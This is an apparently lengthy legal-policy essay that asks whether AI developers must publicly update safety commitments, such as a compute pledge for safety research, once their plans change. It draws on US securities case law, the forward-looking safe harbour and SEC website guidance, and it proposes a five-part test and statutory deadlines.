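Stransky argued that by 1 May Cummins had a duty to supplement what it had said. The judges said he had confused two duties. They let him pursue a claim based on a duty to correct statements about past or present facts, but refused to recognise a duty to update predictions that later events had made inaccurate.

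The judges relied mainly on the text of Rule 10b-5, which tests a statement in light of the circumstances in which the speaker made it. They took this to rule out liability based on later circumstances. They also quoted one of the court's earlier decisions, under which later luck neither excuses a false statement nor makes a true one fraudulent. In the computing example, suppose the executives had secretly planned in January to give safety research 5 percent, but an unexpected investment later allowed them to give it 15. They would still have lied in January. Supporters say that if the law ignores later events that favour the speaker, it should also ignore those that do not.

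Under the decision, companies could still be liable for their predictions. Several other appeals courts had treated optimistic forecasts as too vague to matter to investors, but the Seventh Circuit declined to make that a general rule. It held that anyone who makes a prediction implies that it is sincere and has a reasonable basis. The court sent part of Stransky's case back to the trial court to decide whether the April statements about costs had been wrong and needed correcting, and whether the April predictions had been unreasonable or insincere.

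In a footnote, the judges limited their ruling to predictions about how the company's products would perform and expressed no opinion on "statements of intent to take a certain action". A pledge to give safety research 15 percent of computing power is such a statement, and there is good reason to treat it differently from a prediction. Cummins could not control how many engines would break down, whereas a developer controls which teams use its machines, and its executives know at once when they have changed their minds. *Stransky* gives reasons for refusing a duty to update, but it does not settle whether the duty should apply to statements of intent, which matter most for AI.

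### Gallagher, Higginbotham and periodic reporting

Six years later, in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), the Seventh Circuit added an argument about who should make disclosure rules. The case arose from a long dispute between Abbott, a healthcare company, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over quality control in Abbott's diagnostics business. On 17 March 1999 the FDA sent Abbott a letter threatening severe consequences, but Abbott didn't describe the dispute publicly until the end of September. In November it agreed to pay a $100 million fine and to take 125 products off the market until it had improved its quality control. The share price fell after each announcement, reducing the company's value by more than $5 billion in total. Investors who had bought shares between March and November sued.

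The plaintiffs argued that Abbott should have corrected its annual report. But Abbott had filed that report on 9 March, eight days before the FDA wrote its letter, and Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that the company could not have described a letter that did not yet exist. He used profits to illustrate the difference between correcting and updating. If the report had given the previous year's profit as $500 million when it was really $400 million, Abbott would have had to fix the error. If it had forecast $125 million for the next quarter and the company then earned $100 million, there would have been nothing to correct.

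Easterbrook insisted on a sharp line because American law does not require companies to disclose important news as soon as they have it. They must disclose when they sell securities and in reports due on fixed dates. He described the reports as snapshots, and the quarterly ones have to update only part of the annual report. Between reports, a company may keep quiet about good and bad news unless a specific rule requires disclosure. If every important event obliged a company to revise its last report, it would have to report continuously, and the fixed dates would lose their purpose.

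Reformers had proposed continuous disclosure, notably the American Law Institute in 1978 and an SEC advisory committee in 1996, but neither Congress nor the SEC had adopted it. Easterbrook concluded that judges could not impose it through a rule against fraud, because the law entitles companies to wait until their next reporting date. He accepted that companies must update statements where the law requires it. For example, a company selling new shares must keep its prospectus accurate for as long as it uses it. The SEC has since expanded the list of events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, that listed companies must report within four business days. Supporters of *Gallagher* can point to that list as the proper method, in which a regulator decides event by event what companies must disclose.

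In *Higginbotham v. Baxter* (2007), also captioned *Steelworkers Pension v. Baxter Int'l Inc*, the Seventh Circuit applied the same reasoning to a company that did have something to correct. Managers at the Brazilian subsidiary of Baxter, a medical products company, had reported fictitious sales. Baxter's headquarters heard of the fraud in May 2004, investigated for about two months and announced on 22 July that it would restate three years of earnings. Shareholders complained that it should have disclosed the problem sooner. Easterbrook, who also wrote this opinion, asked what law required a company to update a quarterly report, or 10-Q, more often than quarterly: "That's what the 'Q' means." He added that even a duty to correct leaves managers a reasonable time to find out what happened, because a hasty announcement might itself mislead.

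He also argued that the delay had not increased investors' losses, because the fraud caused the loss and waiting only affected who owned the stock when the news came out. This reasoning makes much more sense for shares, where each buyer takes over a risk from a seller, than for safety commitments. If a developer waits six months to announce that it has stopped doing some kind of test on its models, more hospitals may install them in the meantime without reducing anyone else's risk.

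The argument from periodic reporting has a similar limit. Abbott's investors could expect another report within months, though that wait may grow because the SEC has proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticises the proposal for overstating the benefits and understating the harms. Most safety pledges, however, have no reporting date. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are an exception, and a supporter of *Gallagher* could reasonably say that Anthropic may wait until the next one to disclose a change of practice. But if a developer publishes no regular report, the same rule would let it stay silent indefinitely.

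### What Macquarie decided about silence

The most recent Supreme Court decision in this area is about silence in general rather than updating. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, and one of the main ones was No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41 percent.

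Moab Partners, an investor, based a fraud claim on Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to describe known trends reasonably likely to affect their results. An appeals court in New York ruled that breaking Item 303 could be enough for such a claim. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2024. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Rule 10b-5(b) forbids omissions that make "statements made" misleading, so a court must first identify a statement. The Securities Act of 1933, by contrast, expressly creates liability for leaving required facts out of registration statements, which companies file before selling securities to the public. Sotomayor reasoned that Congress therefore knew how to penalise silence but had not done so in the law behind Rule 10b-5. She compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling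 them only that he had dessert.

Moab objected that companies would enjoy "broad immunity" for fraudulently withholding information the law required them to disclose. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that investors could still sue if the missing information made something the company had said a half-truth, and that the SEC could still enforce Item 303.

*Macquarie* gives this view only limited support. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to say what counts as a statement made, or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. Both questions are central when a developer abandons a pledge, because it has already spoken on the subject. A developer can also give its silence a meaning, so that the silence is no longer a pure omission. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no later than the day it takes effect, so readers who see no new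 version will reasonably infer that the old one still applies. Moab lost with a comparable argument, that investors would take silence under Item 303 to mean there was nothing to report. But Moab was relying on a government regulation, whereas Anthropic's readers would be relying on the company's own words.

### When an opinion misleads

Developers often express safety claims as beliefs, for example that their safeguards are adequate. The main authority on such statements is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision. Omnicare, a healthcare company, had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that drug manufacturers had paid it kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares argued that the statement was untrue.

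In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reasonable investor assumes that a company has an appropriate basis for an opinion about its own legal position. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view, the opinion can mislead by omission. The Court repeated *Omnicare*'s warning against "saying one thing and holding back another" in *Macquarie*.

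*Omnicare* does not require a company to disclose every doubt. Investors know that an opinion often involves weighing conflicting evidence, so one junior lawyer's disagreement need not make it misleading. Similarly, a developer that says "we believe our safeguards are adequate" after a thorough review in which one engineer dissented has probably not misled anyone. It probably has if it says so before its testers have finished, or after the head of testing has told the executives that the safeguards fail, even if the chief executive sincerely disagrees. A court would look at what the developer knew when it spoke. *Omnicare* makes the ban on half-truths considerably stricter, but it does not create a duty to revise an opinion later.

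### The safe harbour for plans

Congress gave companies further protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. The definition in the U.S. Code covers financial forecasts and "the plans and objectives of management for future operations", including plans for products and services. A listed developer's pledge of computing power for safety research would probably qualify, but a claim that this research already receives 15 percent of the developer's computing power would not, because it concerns the present.

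The safe harbour applies to private lawsuits, and a company can use it in any of three ways.

- The company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could cause a different result.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The plaintiff cannot prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading.

The last of these is stricter than the usual standard for fraud, because recklessness is not enough. Suppose a listed developer's chief executive announces the 15 percent pledge without checking whether the company will have enough chips. An investor might persuade a court that this was reckless, but she would still lose unless she could show that he knew the statement was false or misleading.

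The U.S. Code then provides: "Nothing in this section shall impose upon any person a duty to update". Supporters of the narrow view cite this clause as evidence that Congress did not want such a duty. But the clause means only that the safe harbour does not create one, so a court could still find a duty to update in Rule 10b-5 itself without contradicting it. The clause shows that Congress considered a duty to update and chose not to impose one here, but it does not prohibit one.

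The safe harbour also has many exclusions. It covers only companies that must file regular reports with the SEC, and people speaking for them, so a privately held developer with no such obligation cannot use it. It does not cover financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, or statements made in connection with an initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public), a tender offer, or an offering by a partnership or limited liability company. A company loses the protection for three years after certain criminal convictions or an order based on securities fraud. In another case about Baxter, the Seventh Circuit (2004) called the equivalent provision in the Securities Act of 1933 "identical in all significant respects".

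The statute gives no reason for excluding initial public offerings, but one may be that first-time buyers have no past reports against which to judge a company's plans. A developer going public may describe years of safety commitments in its prospectus, and the safe harbour will not protect those descriptions. A prospectus must also be accurate while the company is using it to sell shares, so a developer that dropped an important pledge during the offering might have to amend the prospectus. Even on the narrow view, then, the legislation on selling shares can temporarily impose something very like a duty to update.

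### Repeating a pledge after abandoning it

The narrow view requires more of a developer that speaks about the subject again. In the computing example, the executives need not announce the September cut. But suppose that in October the sales team sends hospitals to a new page saying that safety research "receives 15 percent of our computing power". That statement is false. If the page instead says that "in January we pledged 15 percent for three years", every word is accurate, but a hospital will conclude that the pledge still stands. This is a half-truth, and it is misleading from the moment of publication because it was made after the decision.

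The same applies when an executive cites the January pledge to a legislative committee as an example of responsible conduct but leaves out the September decision, or when a job advertisement invites researchers to join a safety team "backed by" the pledge. The developer may leave the pledge out, or it may mention the pledge and say what has happened to it. Legislators and job applicants are not buying shares, so they would generally need to rely on laws other than Rule 10b-5, but the moral argument is the same.

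This makes secrecy within a company risky. The executives told only the teams concerned, so the recruiter who wrote the advertisement may believe that the pledge is in force, in which case she has not lied. Whether the company has committed fraud could depend on whether a court combines her words with the executives' knowledge. Either way, the advertisement was false when it appeared, so the company should correct it once someone who knows about the cut sees it. A developer that wants to comply with the narrow view must therefore at least tell everyone who speaks for it that the plan has changed.

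### The old pledge on the website

The harder case is the January announcement itself, which stays online unchanged. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2008), the SEC addressed companies' fear that a statement left on their website might count as republished every day, or every time an investor opened it. A press release sent over a news wire goes out once, but the same release on a website can attract new readers for years. If each visit counted as a new statement, companies would have to keep every old page up to date.

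The SEC rejected that theory. It said that companies do not reissue old material "just because the materials or statements remain accessible to the public". But if a company actively restates something, the rules against fraud apply again as of the new date, and the company may have to update the statement to make it accurate as of that date. The SEC also advised that if a reasonable person could not tell that a page describes an earlier time, the company should mark it as historical, for instance by dating it, and keep it in a separate part of the site.

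Under this guidance, whether a developer has restated a pledge depends largely on how it presents the pledge. A developer that keeps a press release dated January in its archive is not restating the pledge in October. If it revises the page in October, marks it "updated" and leaves in the 15 percent figure, it has restated the pledge. By that reasoning, Anthropic's general page about its voluntary commitments should be accurate as of July 2026, when the company last updated it.

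An undated page headed "Our commitments" falls between these cases. The SEC's guidance implies that such a page could mislead, but it also says that accessibility does not "in itself" create a new statement or a duty to update, and as an interpretation it does not bind courts. If a pool owner puts up a "Lifeguard on duty" sign in the morning and the lifeguard goes home at five, swimmers who arrive at six will reasonably believe a lifeguard is there. Someone who thinks that only false statements need correcting can accept that the sign, though true when the owner hung it, is false in the evening. By the same logic, an undated page in the present tense is probably a continuing statement, and leaving it unchanged after September is closer to repeating the pledge than to keeping quiet.

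A lawsuit over SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major cyberattack, gives this reading some support. The SEC accused the company of misleading investors about its security. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but allowed claims that a "Security Statement" on the company's website was materially false (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *SEC v. SolarWinds*, the company had posted the statement before its initial public offering and addressed it to customers. The judge held that it could still support an SEC claim because it remained available to the general public after the offering.

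A developer's page for customers could therefore matter to later investors. But the SEC alleged that SolarWinds had described its security practices falsely, not that it had honestly announced a plan and then dropped it. The agency abandoned the case in November 2025, before any trial. The ruling makes it harder to dismiss a live web page as too old to matter, but it does not establish that a company must take down an outdated pledge.

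### Whether silence pays

Critics of the narrow view object that it rewards a developer for changing its plans quietly. The January pledge brought the company a researcher, a hospital contract and a postponed regulation, all of which it may lose if it announces the cut. If it says nothing and leaves the pledge out of its new material, it may keep them, and under the narrow view it has done nothing wrong. A rival that announces the same cut will look worse.

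Supporters have a partial answer. A company usually has to mention a pledge to keep benefiting from it, and any misleading mention after the decision breaks the rule. Silence may also attract attention. If a developer suddenly stops advertising its safety budget, journalists and recruits will ask why, and the rule forbids it from answering with a half-truth.

This answer is weaker because newspapers, government reports and academic studies also repeat a developer's pledges, often for years. The developer benefits from this repetition without making any new statement, and the narrow view does not require it to tell those repeating an old promise that it is out of date.

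Supporters can also cite the reply in *Macquarie* that other rules deal with silence. But the U.S. Supreme Court could point to Item 303 and to an agency with power to enforce it, while a safety pledge may have no such rule or agency behind it. Easterbrook's argument in *Gallagher* also depends on existing regulation. He left the choice of disclosure rules to Congress and the SEC, which had already built a detailed system of reports. Without such a system, leaving the matter to legislators means that the public gets no notice until they act.

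Enforcing even the narrow rule is difficult when the evidence is inside the company. In *Higginbotham*, the shareholders relied partly on five anonymous witnesses, and the Seventh Circuit said courts should usually discount such evidence steeply because nobody can tell whether the witnesses have a grudge or even exist. Fortune's account of the superalignment team also relied on unnamed sources. Under a duty to update, a critic would still have to prove that the plan had changed, but not that executives had intended to deceive anyone.

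The narrow view also treats partial openness more harshly than silence. Someone could fairly call OpenAI's list of changes to its Preparedness Framework a half-truth, because it left out the footnote on adapted models. xAI gave no account of its revision, so it made no statement about the changes that could be a half-truth. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to replace the old document without explanation. OpenAI could have avoided the half-truth by calling its list a selection of the main changes, but readers still wouldn't have known what the other changes were.

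## The view that a live commitment must be updated when plans change

A hospital's technology manager reads the January pledge in November and concludes that safety research gets 15 percent of the developer's computing power. She is wrong, although nobody has lied to her. On the narrow view, she should have looked at the date or asked the developer. Supporters of a duty to update think the developer should have told her, because it had invited people to count on the pledge for three years, and after September only its own staff knew that the plan had changed.

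### Why people keep relying on some statements

Passengers use a bus company's posted timetable to plan future journeys, not to learn what the company intended when it printed it. If the company cancels the evening service but leaves the old timetable at the stops, it misleads everyone who waits there for an evening bus, even though the timetable was accurate when it went up.

Supporters put a developer's commitments in the same class. If people could trust a three-year pledge only on the day it was announced, it would be of little use to a researcher choosing an employer or a ministry deciding whether to regulate. The developer can also prevent people from relying on an outdated pledge much more easily than they can prevent it themselves. It knows when its plans have changed and can publish a sentence saying so, whereas 2,000 people who rely on the pledge would each have to write to the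 company every few months and might not get an answer.

It is less clear whether American law already contains such a duty. In *Status of the Duty to Update*, Brill (1998) conceded that Rule 10b-5 does not explicitly require companies to revise statements that were true when made. Judges created the duty, and its supporters base it on the rule's clause about omissions. Brill thought the duty existed in at least some circuits, and should exist, but he expected courts to narrow it. One reason was cost, since a company with a duty to update must monitor many more statements than one that only has to correct its errors.

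### Polaroid's movie camera

In the spring of 1978 Polaroid launched Polavision, an instant movie camera, and projected sales of 200,000 units that year, but demand was far weaker. In late October Polaroid told its Austrian manufacturer to make 20,000 fewer units, and in mid-November it cut another 90,000 and halted production. It asked the manufacturer to keep the cuts secret. Between the two cuts, Polaroid announced record company-wide earnings in a quarterly report and said they "continue to reflect substantial expenses associated with Polavision". In February 1979 it disclosed that Polavision's costs were substantially higher than its revenues, and its shares fell about 20 percent.

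Investors sued, and a jury awarded them $9.75 a share. A three-judge appeal panel ordered a new trial but thought a jury could find that the November report had become misleading as Polaroid learned more. The full First Circuit then reheard the case, and in *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation* (1990) the majority accepted that a statement correct when made may, in special circumstances, carry a "forward intent and connotation" that others will naturally rely on. When a statement clearly has that meaning and the facts change, the company may have to say more.

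The investors still lost the case because Polaroid's statement that Polavision was reducing its earnings remained true all winter, even as the losses grew. The investors would have liked to know how large the problem had become, but the statement had not become false. Rosenblum says the court essentially avoided the question of updating, and its remarks about forward intent were not necessary to the result.

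The majority also asked how long such a duty would last. If Polaroid had announced that Polavision was profitable, for how many months afterward would it have had to tell the public if that changed? The investors proposed leaving that to a jury, an answer the majority found "scarcely reassuring".

### Time Warner's other plan

Time bought Warner in 1989, and the combined company had over $10 billion of debt. It ran a well-publicised search for "strategic partners" that would invest billions of dollars. It found only two, and the deals were much smaller than it had hoped. On 6 June 1991 it proposed instead to sell new shares, which would dilute existing shareholders' holdings. Within a week its share price fell from $117 to $94.

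In *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993), the Second Circuit held that a company that announces a goal and a way of reaching it may have to disclose other ways once they are "under active and serious consideration". Time Warner may therefore have had to reveal that it was considering a share sale. It did not have to reveal that its talks with partners were going badly, because its officials had expressed only hope and had not said that a deal was likely or would come by a certain date.

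The duty to update can apply even if the other plan doesn't rule out the original one. Time Warner could have raised some of the money from partners and some from shareholders, but investors might have understood that partners would provide all of it. Similarly, if a developer announces that outside experts will test its next model for dangerous abilities, and then seriously considers replacing most of them with an automated test, it might have to say so even if it intends to keep a few experts.

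### Quaker Oats' debt

The nearest precedent for the computing pledge is a food company's guideline on its borrowing. In October 1993 Quaker Oats told shareholders that its guideline would be to keep debt in "the upper-60 percent range" of its total capital (debt plus shareholders' equity), and it repeated this in November. In September 1994 it reported a ratio of 68.8 percent. By then it had been discussing a merger with Snapple, a drinks company, for months. In November 1994 it announced that it would buy Snapple for $1.7 billion, all of it borrowed. The ratio rose to about 80 percent, and Quaker's shares lost about 10 percent of their value.

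In *Weiner v. Quaker Oats Company* (1997), the Third Circuit revived the part of an investors' lawsuit that concerned Quaker's debt. The trial judge had dismissed the suit, reasoning that nobody could take the company's guideline as an absolute limit on borrowing. The appeal judges found that, even without treating the guideline as unbreakable, investors who had seen it in several documents could reasonably expect Quaker either to keep to it or to announce any significant change. Quaker may therefore have had a duty to disclose such a change, even though it was free to borrow as much as it liked. Supporters want to hold AI developers to much the same rule.

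The investors' second claim, about earnings growth, failed. In August 1994 Quaker's chief executive said he was confident of at least 7 percent growth in the coming year, but the annual report in September committed the company to 7 percent "over time". The Third Circuit held that this qualifier cured any misleading effect of the August statement, since no reasonably careful investor would count on 7 percent in any particular year after reading it.

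### Ordinary forecasts

Earlier that year, another panel of the same court had limited the duty in *Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997). An officer of the clothing retailer had said he was comfortable with analysts' estimates that it would earn $1.20 to $1.30 a share. Investors argued that the company therefore had to disclose any later information that would materially change the estimate.

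The judges disagreed, reasoning that a forecast needs updating only if it implies some fact that stays "alive" in investors' minds, and that an ordinary forecast implies only that the company made it reasonably and in good faith. They feared that a broader duty would lead companies to publish far fewer specific forecasts and more statements of vague hope. But they left open the possibility of a duty to update when a company has announced a fundamental change of course, such as a merger, and then radically alters its plans.

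### How rarely investors win

In the Time Warner and Quaker Oats cases, the courts allowed investors to continue their lawsuits but did not find that either company had broken the law. Akin Gump reports that many courts accept the duty in principle but usually hesitate to hold a company liable for breaching it. In *United States v. Schiff* (2010), the Third Circuit confined the duty to a "narrow range" of statements about fundamental changes such as mergers, takeovers and liquidations. At least one court has also read the safe harbour for forward-looking statements as barring private lawsuits over a failure to update.

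Akin Gump describes a rare success, *Finnerty v. Stiefel Laboratories* (2014). Stiefel had told its employees that it would "continue to be privately held". It then began merger talks without telling them and bought back a former employee's shares. A jury found for him, and the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the verdict. An outside investor might have thought the statement vague, but Stiefel was so proud of being private that its employees could take it as an assurance that the company was not for sale.

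The result may have depended more on another rule, which requires a company to disclose important news before trading in its own shares. Even so, the court's attention to the audience is useful for AI. "Safety comes before speed" may mean little to a stranger but a great deal to a researcher who has heard the chief executive cite it as the reason for delaying two models.

### The dispute over Khoja v. Orexigen

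Perhaps the broadest version of the duty comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The D&O Diary (2019), a blog about lawsuits against company directors and officers, recounts the case. Orexigen was testing whether its obesity drug, Contrave, increased the risk of heart problems. When the study was a quarter complete, the results unexpectedly seemed to show that the drug benefited the heart. The FDA warned that these results were highly uncertain, but Orexigen made them public by attaching a patent application to an SEC filing, and its share price surged. By the halfway point, the benefit had disappeared. According to the investors in the case, executives left the new results out of their next filings and a call with investors.

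In August 2018 the Ninth Circuit revived most of the investors' lawsuit. As the blog summarises the opinion, a company must update a statement of fact if later events have "diminished" its "value" or "weight". Orexigen's former executives asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had gone further than any other appeals court by creating a duty to update accurate statements about the past. The investors replied that it had merely applied the familiar duty to correct. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2019, which left the ruling in place without endorsing or rejecting it. The D&O Diary criticises the standard as unworkably vague and close to a requirement of continuous disclosure.

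Both sides' readings are plausible. The early results remained accurate as a report on the first quarter of the study, but they were probably wrong from the start as evidence that Contrave protects the heart, and the later data revealed the error. The same ambiguity arises when a developer publishes reassuring safety tests and a better test later finds a danger the model had all along. A duty to correct would cover most such cases. The Ninth Circuit's wording would be a poor guide for commitments, because almost any news diminishes the weight of something a developer has said.

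### A test for AI commitments

Together, the decisions suggest a test for AI commitments that is narrower than the Ninth Circuit's wording. A developer would owe the public an update if all five of these conditions hold.

1. It made a specific statement about conduct that it controls.
2. People can still reasonably rely on the statement.
3. It has made a decision that contradicts the statement.
4. The change would matter to a reasonable member of the audience.
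5. It has not yet given that audience adequate notice.

The January pledge easily meets the condition on specific conduct. It gives a percentage and a period, and the executives decide who uses the machines. Time Warner, by contrast, depended on others agreeing to become its partners, and Burlington depended on customers buying coats. If the developer had instead predicted that its next model would refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests, that would have been closer to an ordinary forecast, and a disappointing result would not by itself require an update. The developer would still have to avoid half-truths when describing the model.

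Continuing reliance is also easy to establish, because the developer said "three years" and only eight months have passed. At least for commitments with a fixed term, this answers the question that troubled the judges in the Polaroid case. When a developer sets no term, people could reasonably rely on a commitment until the developer withdraws or replaces it, or until it is plainly obsolete. For example, a promise about how to test a model lapses when the developer retires the model. Repeating a commitment extends the period in which people can reasonably rely on it, as it did for Quaker's guideline.

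The September decision contradicts the pledge because the developer cannot give safety research both 15 percent and 5 percent. Much bad news would not meet this condition, because it would not contradict the pledge. If the executives had kept the 15 percent but moved the safety team into the product division, many researchers would have been alarmed, but the pledge would have remained accurate, as Polaroid's sentence about expenses did.

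A developer might argue that it promised only an average. Suppose it gives safety research 15 percent of its computing power for eight months and 5 percent for the next twelve. If its total computing power stays constant, it could still average 15 percent over the three years by providing 22.5 percent for the last sixteen months. The argument fails if the executives have no plan for making up the difference. If they have adopted one, they can argue that they are keeping the pledge, but they should publish the schedule because most readers would have understood the pledge to mean 15 percent throughout.

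Whether a change is material should depend on whether it matters to the people to whom the developer addressed the commitment and who were likely to act on it, such as the researcher, the hospital and the ministry. A two-thirds cut in the research budget would matter to all of them, whatever it did to the share price. Here the test departs from *Schiff*, where the court confined the duty to mergers and similar events and would probably not have counted a change in a research budget. That limit helps protect companies from having to report every development that affects a forecast, but the test already gives developers much of that protection because it covers only specific commitments and only decisions that contradict them.

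Finally, the developer has not given adequate notice, because it told only the teams concerned. Adequate notice could be short. In *Finnerty*, the Eleventh Circuit said that Stiefel could have disclosed that it was considering a sale without describing its merger talks. According to Akin Gump, the Third Circuit has suggested that a company should update promptly and preferably in the same medium as the original statement. For the January pledge, this means a notice on the website where the pledge appeared, with a link from the pledge to the notice.

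The qualifier "over time", which protected Quaker, is a bad model for such notices. The court assumed that a careful investor would see it in the annual report and adjust her expectations. A hospital manager does not compare successive versions of a developer's documents to find out whether "will" has become "aims to". If a developer weakens a commitment by rewording it, it should point out the new wording in the notice.

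### When the duty arises

The example dates the change to September, but the change probably took months. Suppose an executive proposes the cut in July, the chance of its adoption is 30 percent by August, the executives approve it in September, and the machines move to the new project in December. A duty to update could begin at any of these points.

The *Time Warner* standard of "active and serious consideration" would probably require a notice in July or August. Early notice gives people a chance to object while the executives are still undecided, and it protects a researcher who is about to resign from another job. But if the developer published a notice every time a cut became 30 percent likely, about seven in ten notices would describe cuts that never happened, and readers would learn to ignore them. Executives might also avoid writing down proposals, or stop asking the safety team for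 its opinion, so that a discussion wouldn't count as "serious".

Waiting until the change is likely would reduce the false alarms, but someone would have to estimate the likelihood. The U.S. Supreme Court judges whether merger talks are material by weighing the probability of a merger against its magnitude. The trial court in the case that set this test had used a much stricter one, asking whether the talks were "destined, with reasonable certainty" to produce an agreement in principle. Both tests are easier to apply years later, when a court has the documents, than in August, when executives disagree and each has a reason to call the cut unlikely. In a case that Akin Gump describes, a court held that companies need not disclose tentative internal estimates unless the estimates are certain enough to show that the published figures are materially misleading.

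The Quaker Oats case also fits this trigger. The investors argued that by August 1994 Quaker must have known that any deal with Snapple would push its debt far above the guideline. They did not claim that the companies had settled their terms by then. The case is a good reason to require notice before a formal decision if the outcome is no longer in real doubt, because a board could otherwise postpone its vote to keep an old promise in circulation.

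The best general trigger for an update is the decision to change plans. Executives know when they have approved a change, and there is usually a record of it. Few notices would turn out to be false alarms. The main drawback is that the public hears too late to influence the decision, but the duty to update is meant to prevent false beliefs, not to give outsiders a say in the decision.

This trigger works less well when nobody makes a formal decision, such as when a product team borrows the safety researchers' machines and never returns them. In that case, the duty could begin when an executive responsible for the pledge learns that the developer is missing it and does not promptly restore the promised share. If the developer measured that share every quarter, nobody could plausibly claim to have overlooked a shortfall for a year.

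A change is easier to prove once it has taken effect, because the machines are by then doing different work. But if the developer could wait until then to give notice, it could recruit researchers throughout the autumn on the strength of a pledge it had already abandoned. Some changes are also irreversible. Suppose a developer has promised three months of outside testing before releasing any model with open weights, and on Monday it decides to skip the tests and release one on Friday. A notice the following week would be almost useless, since people could already have copied the weights. The developer should publish the notice before Friday, early enough for people to react.

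A developer would therefore have to give notice promptly after the decision, and before acting on it if the action is hard to reverse. The Third Circuit left the meaning of "timely" to the facts of each case, but a statute can set a number of days. Executives could deliberate in private until the decision, but they could not use the pledge to persuade people while concealing that they were seriously considering abandoning it. If the chief executive presented the pledge to the hospital in August as a settled policy, she would be telling a half-truth.

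### A reserved right to amend

Developers' safety frameworks often include a clause allowing revision, and critics of the duty argue that this clause gives readers enough notice. Some case law supports them. The judges in *Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* distinguished an earlier takeover case in which the buyer had stated its intentions unequivocally, "providing no contingency for changing circumstances". A developer that reserves a right to amend has provided for changing circumstances. Courts also excuse companies that attach specific warnings to their predictions. In *Illinois State Board of Investment v. Authentidate* (2010), the Second Circuit rejected a claim about expected changes to a contract because the company had said there was "no guarantee" of an agreement. But a standard warning at the start of a conference call that named no particular risks was not enough to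 defeat another claim.

The argument is mistaken because a warning that something may change is not notice that it has changed. Bus companies print "subject to change" on their timetables, and passengers still expect a new timetable when the times change. If anything, a right to amend a document encourages people to rely on the current text, because it suggests that the developer will change its policy by changing the document. Quaker's investors knew that the company could revise its guideline, since it had announced a higher figure in 1993. The Third Circuit took that announcement as a reason to expect another if the guideline changed again.

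The effect of a clause depends on its wording.

| Clause | What a reader can infer | Effect on the duty to update |
|---|---|---|
| "We may revise this policy." | The policy could change, but this text is current | The duty remains |
| "We will publish any revision before it takes effect." | If there is no new text, nothing has changed | The duty is stronger |
| "We may drop this test if a rival releases a similar model without it." | The test depends on what rivals do | The duty remains if outsiders cannot tell that the developer has used the exception |
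| "We may depart from this policy without telling anyone." | The text may not describe what the developer does | There is little or no duty |

Anthropic's policy contains a promise like the one in the second row. OpenAI's clause about rivals resembles the one in the third row, but OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. To escape the duty honestly, a developer would have to admit next to the commitment that nobody should rely on it, as in the last row. The commitment would then do little to attract researchers or reassure a ministry.

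Reserving a right to amend a commitment is a much better defence against a duty to perform it than against a duty to update it. If a developer says from the start that it may lower the 15 percent, people who accepted the pledge on those terms have a weaker complaint when it does. They can still complain if the developer lowers the figure and lets them go on believing that the old one applies.

### Secrets

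Announcing the September cut might reveal to the developer's competitors that it is preparing an unusually large training run. The trial judge in the Quaker Oats case had a similar worry, that disclosing plans to borrow would amount to disclosing the Snapple negotiations. The Third Circuit answered that Quaker had raised its debt guideline in 1993 without alerting anyone to particular acquisitions, so it could probably have done so again. The court added that even if investors had guessed about the negotiations, only Congress, and not judges, could create an exception to disclosure because complying might be "bad for business".

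The first answer applies to most AI commitments. The developer can say that safety research will receive 5 percent from September without describing the model that will use the rest. If the figure alone still reveals something, that is a consequence of the developer's choice to publish a figure in January, when it wanted people to know it, rather than keep its budget private.

Security is a harder problem because a notice could help thieves as well as rivals. Suppose a developer has promised to keep its most capable model's weights on machines with no internet connection, and then connects some of them to speed up its work. A detailed notice would tell attackers where to look. The developer could instead say that its published description of weight security no longer applies and that the new arrangements are less strict in some respects. In *City of Edinburgh v. Pfizer* (2014), Pfizer had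 issued a press release telling investors to draw no conclusion from interim drug trial results, without disclosing the results. Akin Gump reports that the court said this would have ended any duty to update earlier remarks about them.

Even a general withdrawal might attract attackers, so a short delay may be justified while the developer installs other protections. The delay should end on a fixed date, because a company can describe almost any embarrassing change as a security matter. The developer should also say whether the new arrangements are weaker, as in the example. If it says only that they are "different", a ministry that relied on the old promise will not know whether it needs to act.

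## The view that statutes should require changes to be published

If judges infer the duty, a developer that cuts its safety research in September and announces the cut in November may not learn whether the notice was late until somebody sues, perhaps years later. Supporters of legislation want lawmakers to settle such questions in advance by specifying which documents a developer must keep current, how many days it has to publish a change, and which official can seek a penalty if it doesn't comply.

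### A date, a form and a regulator

A statutory deadline for publishing changes may be too strict for some changes and too lax for others, but the developer can plan for it and outsiders can tell when the developer has missed it. A posted speed limit has the same advantage over an instruction to drive at "a reasonable speed", whose meaning a motorist may learn only in court.

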